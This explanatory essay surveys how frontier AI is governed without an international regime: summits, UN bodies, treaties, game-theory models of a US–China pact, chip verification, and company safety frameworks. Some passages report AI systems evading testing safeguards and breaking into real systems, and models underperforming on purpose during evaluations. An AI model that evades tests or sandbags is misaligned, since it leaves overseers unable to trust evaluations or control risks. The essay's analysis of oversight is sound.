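# How frontier AI is governed in the absence of an international regime

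## What an international regime would do, and what exists now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. The developers are based in a handful of countries and people almost everywhere use their models, but no binding international regime covers the developers or the models. An international regime is a set of rules and institutions that several states have agreed on for one issue, with some means of checking that members comply. Such regimes exist for civil aviation and the control of nuclear weapons.

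Frontier AI is instead governed by default arrangements that nobody designed as international rules. These include the safety policies that companies write for themselves, national export laws, chip deals between governments, and limited contact between Washington and Beijing.

Such a practice can have considerable force. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. This decision determined who in the world could use the model first, though, as the magazine UN Today pointed out, no government had ordered it and no international body oversaw it.

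In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies make many of the most important decisions about AI, including what to build, how fast, and when to release it. States still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. In his account, states and companies lack a common plan and any strong incentive to make one.

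A regime complex is a middle ground between a single regime and none, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue and have no hierarchy among them. Climate change is the usual example, with a framework treaty, a scientific panel, several funds and a coalition of cities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI governance would take the same form. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had backed the idea, but by early 2024 the search for a single body had faded. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer a network of institutions to a central authority because it can adapt faster, but the Carnegie paper also warned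 that a regime complex could leave gaps and let states choose whichever forum suits them best.

### Six functions of a regime

The Carnegie Endowment sorted proposals for AI institutions into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits, and promoting collective security. These categories are too broad for judging a particular arrangement. "Collective security", for example, could cover inspections, urgent warnings between governments, and sanctions, which older regimes assign to different people under different rules. Six narrower functions are easier to look for: common standards, verification, notice of incidents, access for other states, settlement of disputes, and enforcement.

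Aviation is the clearest example of common standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness and annexes them to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A government whose rules differ from a standard has to notify ICAO, so that other governments can find out about the difference. The equivalent for frontier AI would be an agreed list of dangerous capabilities, agreed tests for them, and safeguards that depend on the test results.

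Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material and compare the result with the declaration. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. This depends on uranium and plutonium being scarce, physical and measurable. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, and UN Today called verification close to impossible for a technology this hard to define and monitor.

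The rules on reporting nuclear accidents came out of the Soviet Union's failure to report Chernobyl promptly. On 28 April 1986, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government had announced any accident. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government that has an accident with possible effects across a border to tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. An AI version would first have to define an accident, including whether it is enough that a model broke into a real company's network during a test but did no damage there.

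An international regime gives outside states a reason to join by offering them access to technology and expertise. States that renounced nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps its poorer members with radiotherapy equipment and training. In AI, the scarce resources are compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) and the expertise to test models built by others.

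States can disagree about what even good rules mean. Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides such disputes, and states can appeal to the International Court of Justice. After Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017, Qatar brought a case against them before the Council. The four states contested the Council's jurisdiction, and in 2020 the Court ruled that the Council could hear the case. Because a political deal reopened the airspace in 2021, the procedure made only a modest contribution, which was to keep Qatar's legal claim alive until then.

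Enforcement does not require a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of governments that sets rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty or court. It publishes lists of countries whose controls fall short and, in the worst cases, calls on governments to apply countermeasures. Banks everywhere become wary of the listed countries. This is probably the most useful of the six precedents for AI, because nearly everything states have agreed on AI so far is also voluntary.

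### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Governments began with summits. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. In Seoul the following May, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own policies for handling severe risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its title and was called the AI Action Summit. Chesterman reports that many who attended found it more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. India hosted the February 2026 summit, which the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists as the AI Impact Summit.

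The summits' most lasting results are shared evidence and a set of company promises. The expert report gave governments a common text to argue from. It includes the finding, quoted by Kerry and colleagues, that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate." The Seoul summit left each company to write its own standards.

Bletchley also led governments to set up AI institutes, whose technical staff test models and develop testing methods. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission joined their institutes in a network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network does the groundwork for common standards, because governments cannot agree on which test results are dangerous until they measure the same thing in the same way. Nothing else that governments have built for AI comes closer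 to verification, though it is still not very close to it. There is no agreement between states for the members to check, and the network cannot require any company to let it in. The institutes have also been sensitive to politics. Chesterman notes that both the British and the American institutes were renamed within two years of Bletchley.

Fairly small groups did all this work. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI counted the members of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. According to Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, only seven states were party to all seven, and these were the members of the G7, the group of rich industrial democracies. At least a hundred other states were party to none. The count covers only selective groups, most of which produced non-binding declarations, and it leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member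 states adopted. But it does show that the people writing the first drafts came from very few places.

The UN responded to that imbalance by creating two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research and publish a yearly report, but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every government. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives its purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with the aim of helping to meet development goals and close digital divides. Neither body covers military AI.

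The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over a thousand other organisations. No earlier AI meeting in this account had nearly as broad a membership. The programme published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside one hour for the Panel's report, followed by two hours of government statements.

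The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, which records the discussion and commits nobody to anything. The recurring themes CADE identifies are AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. They do not include tests or limits for frontier models. The UN bodies therefore provide shared evidence, which is needed before any of the six functions can be performed, and a place to press for access. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres described them similarly to the Security Council in November, saying that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence.

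### One treaty and one pledge

States already have a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report the measures they take to a conference of the parties. They settle disputes by negotiation.

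On paper, the convention has standards, light checking and a dispute clause, which is more than any other instrument here offers, but it does little to govern frontier AI. The parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and research and development before release mostly falls outside it. Each state may also choose how far to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies. The most important decisions about a frontier model, on training it and testing it inside the company, fall largely into these gaps.

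By contrast, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals directly with frontier models but has no legal force. It has no connection with the 2025 summit beyond the city and the host. President Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting that led to it at the Élysée on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which had six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Call remained open to new signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with the addition of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, which no longer included the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

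The missing signatories matter more than these changes. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). By then the United States had its own agreement, which President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign in September. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

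The Call covers more of the six functions than any other existing initiative, but its commitments vary in strength. On standards, the signatories commit to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. On outside testing, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. The reference to existing practices allows a company to carry on as before. On incidents, the signatories see value in sharing timely information and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The plainest commitment is that developers will have the means to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

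Nobody is assigned to check whether the signatories comply. They leave compliance to each country's authorities, so the Call has only as much force in each country as that country's own law. It sets no common limits on risk, which is Stanciuc's main observation, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth. Governments also published different wordings. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the urgent priorities, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian copy omits verification.

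### Calls for something stronger

Several governments have called for more than this. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release, in response to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would cover two of the six functions and come close to covering a third. Neither the United States nor China signed, and China has been promoting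 its own international AI organisation.

At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

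Participants at the Barbados meeting emphasized access more than the European texts do. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly fund regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

Even if states granted all these requests, two functions would remain largely unfilled. No instrument in force or proposed gives anyone the power to decide a dispute between two states over a frontier model, or to penalise a government or company that breaks its commitments.

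### Five tests of whether an arrangement works

An arrangement may perform some of the functions of an international regime even if nobody designed it as one, while a formal declaration may perform none of them. Five questions help to establish which functions an arrangement performs, whether it is a treaty, an export rule or a company's own policy.

An arrangement's coverage is best measured by the developers and models it governs, and then by the people who bear the risk but have no say in it. Counting the states that take part can mislead. Although 163 countries took part in the Global Dialogue, it governs no models. One government's licensing decision can govern several of the world's most capable models if the companies that build them are in its territory.

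**Does anyone check compliance?** It matters a great deal who checks. A company can report on itself, it can invite an outsider in on its own terms, or an outsider can have the right to enter and publish findings. IAEA inspectors have that right, at least in part. Frontier AI companies have mostly reported on themselves or invited outsiders in on their own terms.

The rules should be predictable enough for a developer, a customer or a foreign ministry to work out in advance what will happen in a given case. The Paris signatories included a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" among their points of agreement. But their qualifier "where appropriate" makes the rules unpredictable, because the party that owes the duty also decides when it applies.

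**Who answers for failures?** Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, Xinhua reported. Accountability is harder when AI harms people abroad, because they have no vote over the developer's regulator and may have no court to go to. In the Government.nl text of the Paris Call, policy makers recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not propose how.

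A treaty is harder to abandon than current AI arrangements when leaders or commercial interests change. A state that wants to leave the Chicago Convention must give a year's notice, which gives it time to reconsider and others time to press it to stay. A company can rewrite its safety policy quickly, and a new administration can rename an institute or drop an informal practice without explaining why. Guterres's deadline is also vulnerable to a change of leaders, because his term ends on 31 December 2026 and the framework he asked for will fall due under his successor.

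## Why the leading AI states have not agreed on binding rules

The framework that Guterres wants within a year would have to bind the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Neither government has accepted binding limits on frontier AI. A standard explanation from game theory is that two rivals can both press on even when both would prefer mutual restraint. This explains a good deal and helps identify what an agreement would need. But it assumes that both governments want mutual restraint, which is doubtful for the current US administration.

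### A game with two states

Suppose that two states each choose between restraining their AI development and pressing on, and that neither can see what the other has chosen. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts illustrative numbers on the outcomes. Each state values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both restrain themselves, 20% if one presses on, and 40% if both do. After subtracting development costs, Gan gets these payoffs:

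| | B restrains itself | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A presses on** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

A does better by pressing on, whether B restrains itself (3.2 against 2.5) or presses on too (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same choice, so both press on and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without monitoring would not help, because signing it would not change these payoffs.

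The game changes if one state racing alone is as dangerous as two. Raising the chance of catastrophe from a lone racer from 20% to 40% in Gan's formula lowers that racer's payoff to 2.2 and the other state's to 0.4. Mutual restraint, at 2.5, is then the best result for both, and neither would want to cheat on a partner that was holding back. Both may still race, because neither can see what the other is doing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a state that is at least two-thirds sure the other is holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

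*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Reliable information about the other side can be enough for states to cooperate in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty, because a state that sees its rival holding back still gains by pressing on.

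### When cheating stops paying

A state will comply if the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose cheating gains a state 3 and getting caught costs it 10. The chance of detection then has to exceed 30% for the state to comply. At 20%, its expected loss is only 2, so it cheats. If the penalty were 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60%, and if the penalty were below 3, even certain detection would not deter the state.

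Gan's payoffs give a similar result. Undetected cheating yields 3.2, which is 0.7 more than compliance (2.5) and 2.2 more than the open race that follows if a state is caught (1.0). The required chance of detection is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is fairly modest, since at the start of the pause Gan models, a monitoring system that took 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme would be enough.

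However, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that thinks a single breach could be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection than is needed to make cheating unprofitable.

Cheating must also bring a real loss. No court or sanctions body would punish a cheating superpower, so in Gan's game the penalty is that the other state resumes development. That threat is credible only if the other state would rather resume than stay paused, so the danger that makes a pact worth having can also make it harder to enforce. In one version of the game, based on a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading state would then rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat is not credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race more survivable.

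States also have to detect cheating in time to respond. In Gan's main example, the weaker state is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. Both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that began a year into it would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. Monitoring has to become more intensive as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pact is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pact would last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the pact could never start. The pact also could not start at the original cost if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

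These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose all the national values for illustration and says that no evidence guides those placed on survival and control. But the window shrank in every variation Gan tried that had one to begin with.

Faster detection also makes cheating less rewarding. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first state to break an agreement may have close to a 50% chance of winning the race that follows if the other side notices quickly. Its chance is much higher if it has time to build a large lead.

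Gan's calculation counts only the resources spent on monitoring. It omits the risk posed by what inspectors might learn, which governments care about a great deal. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can endanger a state's security.

### What the governments want

The United States opposes binding international rules on principle. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That week his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that there were no grounds for a pause or new global structures, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay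 zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

Washington also discourages other governments from building institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that it would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami. It instead offers partners "innovation sovereignty", which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as contributing to new technology through partnerships among free-market economies. Even for its talks with China, it suggested that the labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

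In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues attribute the American position to the country's lead in AI. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so it has no reason to accept binding international rules. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that the United States has no regulatory standard of its own that it wants other countries to adopt.

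The United States' ability to control its own developers through domestic law may partly explain why it has not agreed to binding rules. But American law cannot restrain a developer in China, and that restraint is what the United States would gain from a pact. Domestic control is an adequate substitute only if Washington expects to stay ahead or thinks the risk from a foreign model is small.

China's position is more open, at least in public. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with Xi Jinping's. But Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone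 who copies them has the model. A government can hold both positions as long as the oversight it supports does not involve inspectors. China also risks little by supporting oversight while American opposition keeps any proposal from being tested.

Leicht thinks both powers would see too much to lose from inspection, since both now guard their leading models as strategic assets. Each also distrusts the institutions the other builds. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, notes that some in Washington saw China's new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

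The European Union has binding rules at home in its AI Act, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe its focus shifting from safety towards competitiveness, which they attribute to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about growth. France and Germany had already lobbied successfully to weaken the Act's requirements for the large general models that other products build on. The Act has also had less influence abroad than hoped, as many countries that might have copied it have chosen lighter rules or deals with Washington or Beijing. The British government, too, promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

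That account dates from March 2026, and European governments have since become bolder. In September, the President of the European Commission was among the leaders who called for mandatory testing. This was a fairly easy demand for European leaders to make, though, because most of the companies it would burden are American or Chinese.

Middle powers, which have influence and some AI industry but no leading developer, put access to foreign chips and models first. They depend on both, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that fear of losing access has reduced support for strict rules. Leicht doubts that middle powers could lead a negotiation anyway. They have little leverage over the two great powers and know less about AI, and either power could see their proposals as a ploy to catch up. If they joined a process led by China, they would risk their supply of American chips and models. The two-state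 game leaves these countries out, although their populations would share in any catastrophe.

### Two diagnoses of deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that this conflict of interests makes binding coordination close to impossible at present, and that better summits or clearer principles will not fix it. They also describe obstacles that would remain even if Washington and Beijing changed their minds. International bodies cannot enforce rules against powerful members, and the UN works by consensus, so its agreements tend to go only as far as the least willing government will accept. Regulators lack the computing power, staff and legal authority to examine models themselves, so they mostly rely on what developers tell them. Governments also disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to establish when a rule has been broken. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after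 a crisis.

Leicht thinks that no arrangement for governing AI would satisfy everyone now, because no major AI power wants anything that the others could accept. In Leicht's view, many of the people who design institutions instead treat AI governance as a difficult coordination problem, assuming that such an arrangement exists and that researchers just need to find it.

Governments also change their view of AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty, which makes agreement harder. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. It almost failed once AI became politically prominent, because senior politicians had little reason to trust compromises that officials had made with other priorities in mind.

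Leicht argues that most foreign ministries did not grasp what was at stake, noting that governments hardly bargained when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. That claim is harder to defend after the General Assembly speeches and joint declarations of autumn 2026, though Leicht's argument about incentives has held up better.

The two-state prisoner's dilemma applies only if both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. If one prefers the race, a situation game theorists call Deadlock, there is no shared gain for inspections to protect. Trump's remark to the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution fits Deadlock better than the prisoner's dilemma. China's objection, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, is to the burden of verification. Better technology could reduce that burden, but it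 would not persuade a government that does not want limits.

### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts much of this but still thinks a pact is possible. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body. Like the game, the proposal starts from the problem that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Wagman does not expect the two governments to agree on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster.

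The two sides would therefore agree in advance on warning signs rather than a permanent limit on the pace of development. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If they showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice, which is the condition worked out above.

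This is a partial answer to Leicht. A pact that applies only when there are warning signs would delay AI development less than a general pause, so a government that would reject a pause might accept it. But the government would still have to believe that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify some delay. Several of the signs are also hard to see from outside. Satellite images cannot show how much of a company's research is done by AI, so inspectors would need access to the company.

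Others doubt that an agreement can do without trust entirely. Brookings, a Washington think tank, recommends regular technical exchanges between the two governments and would postpone red lines until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) side with Wagman. Their draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, relies on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

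An agreement would probably also need to let states withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will prefer an agreement they can leave because they expect their view of AI to change quickly. It also argues that an agreement that takes away too much sovereignty makes violations more likely.

### What inspectors could check today

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore rely on checking the chips that AI systems run on.

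*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into monitoring declared data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. Declared data centres are the easiest place to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware-based methods, rates on-site inspection, cloud companies' usage records, and coarse monitoring of electricity use as ready now. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network activity. It has reached 95% accuracy where operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

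These methods can show that a data centre exists and roughly how busy it is. Finding out exactly what it is computing still requires access to the operator's code or data, which China refuses. Technologies that might avoid this, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, are much less mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even the shortest total, five and a half years, is longer than the three-year pause in Gan's example.

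New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Servers at known places can check a chip's location by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says export controls would be a good place to try these methods, but adds that they can detect violations without being able to enforce the rules on their own.

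Hidden data centres are the biggest gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Researchers have identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

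Satellite imagery could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal. This estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But more efficient algorithms will let smaller sites do dangerous work, so some proposals would restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

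A very large secret project would need many chips, a lot of electricity and many people who could talk, so the 30% chance of detection in the worked example may be achievable. Nobody has measured that chance, however, and it could be far lower for a small site. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would follow a violation, so their work covers only the detection half of the condition for a pact of the kind Wagman describes.

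Engineers have begun to build the missing verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by people who work on such systems, describes a pilot in which the engineering firm Amodo records the network traffic of a single rack of Nvidia chips so that a checker can rerun the declared work and compare the results. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. The aim is to confirm narrow claims without revealing a model's weights. For example, a checker could confirm that a group of chips is only running a finished model and not training a new one.

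Leicht replies that this kind of progress makes verification technically possible but does not make it acceptable to two suspicious governments. Chinese and Western researchers have at least started to work together on the problem of acceptability. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), compares checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

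## Company safety policies as the working rules

Because governments have not agreed on limits for frontier AI, developers train and release their most capable models largely under rules they wrote themselves. Those rules include safety frameworks, which are published company policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

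The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to name the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and publish both before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but under the commitments nobody was responsible for checking that they complied.

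*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers that had published a policy before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. Nine are American, and the others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. None is Chinese, although Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, signed the commitments in Seoul.

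Zhipu also releases its main models with open weights, which makes any framework harder to apply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or close an account after release. Once people can download the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason to protect weights from theft. Zhipu may do safety testing despite its absence from METR's list, but outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

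In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on how well they had kept an earlier set of American pledges, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and most companies scored zero on protecting model weights. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the design of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify what capability would make the company pause development.

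Both studies grade documents. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well and then ignore its policy.

### From threshold to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow, because each capability it tracks has only two thresholds. It tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

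In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

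OpenAI tests models during development and again before release, trying to draw out everything a model can do. It also has to allow for a model that underperforms on purpose, in which case it must find a better way to test the model or assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities.

The threshold a model reaches determines when it needs safeguards. A High model needs them before release, along with security controls during development. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate at that level, its policy is to "halt further development". An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

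In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It also tightened restrictions on testing the model (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for concern, a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face during a model evaluation. The company said it was securing its research environments and monitoring more of what its models write as they reason.

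On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model within days, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

OpenAI's case is fairly good evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on a flagship product and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. But the framework left OpenAI to write the standard for resuming work and to decide whether it had met that standard. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

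The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google's framework adds early warnings called "alert thresholds", which sit below the dangerous capability level and should flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses one, Google works out how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. A model that reaches the dangerous level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, then approves or rejects the release. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google requires these deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company.

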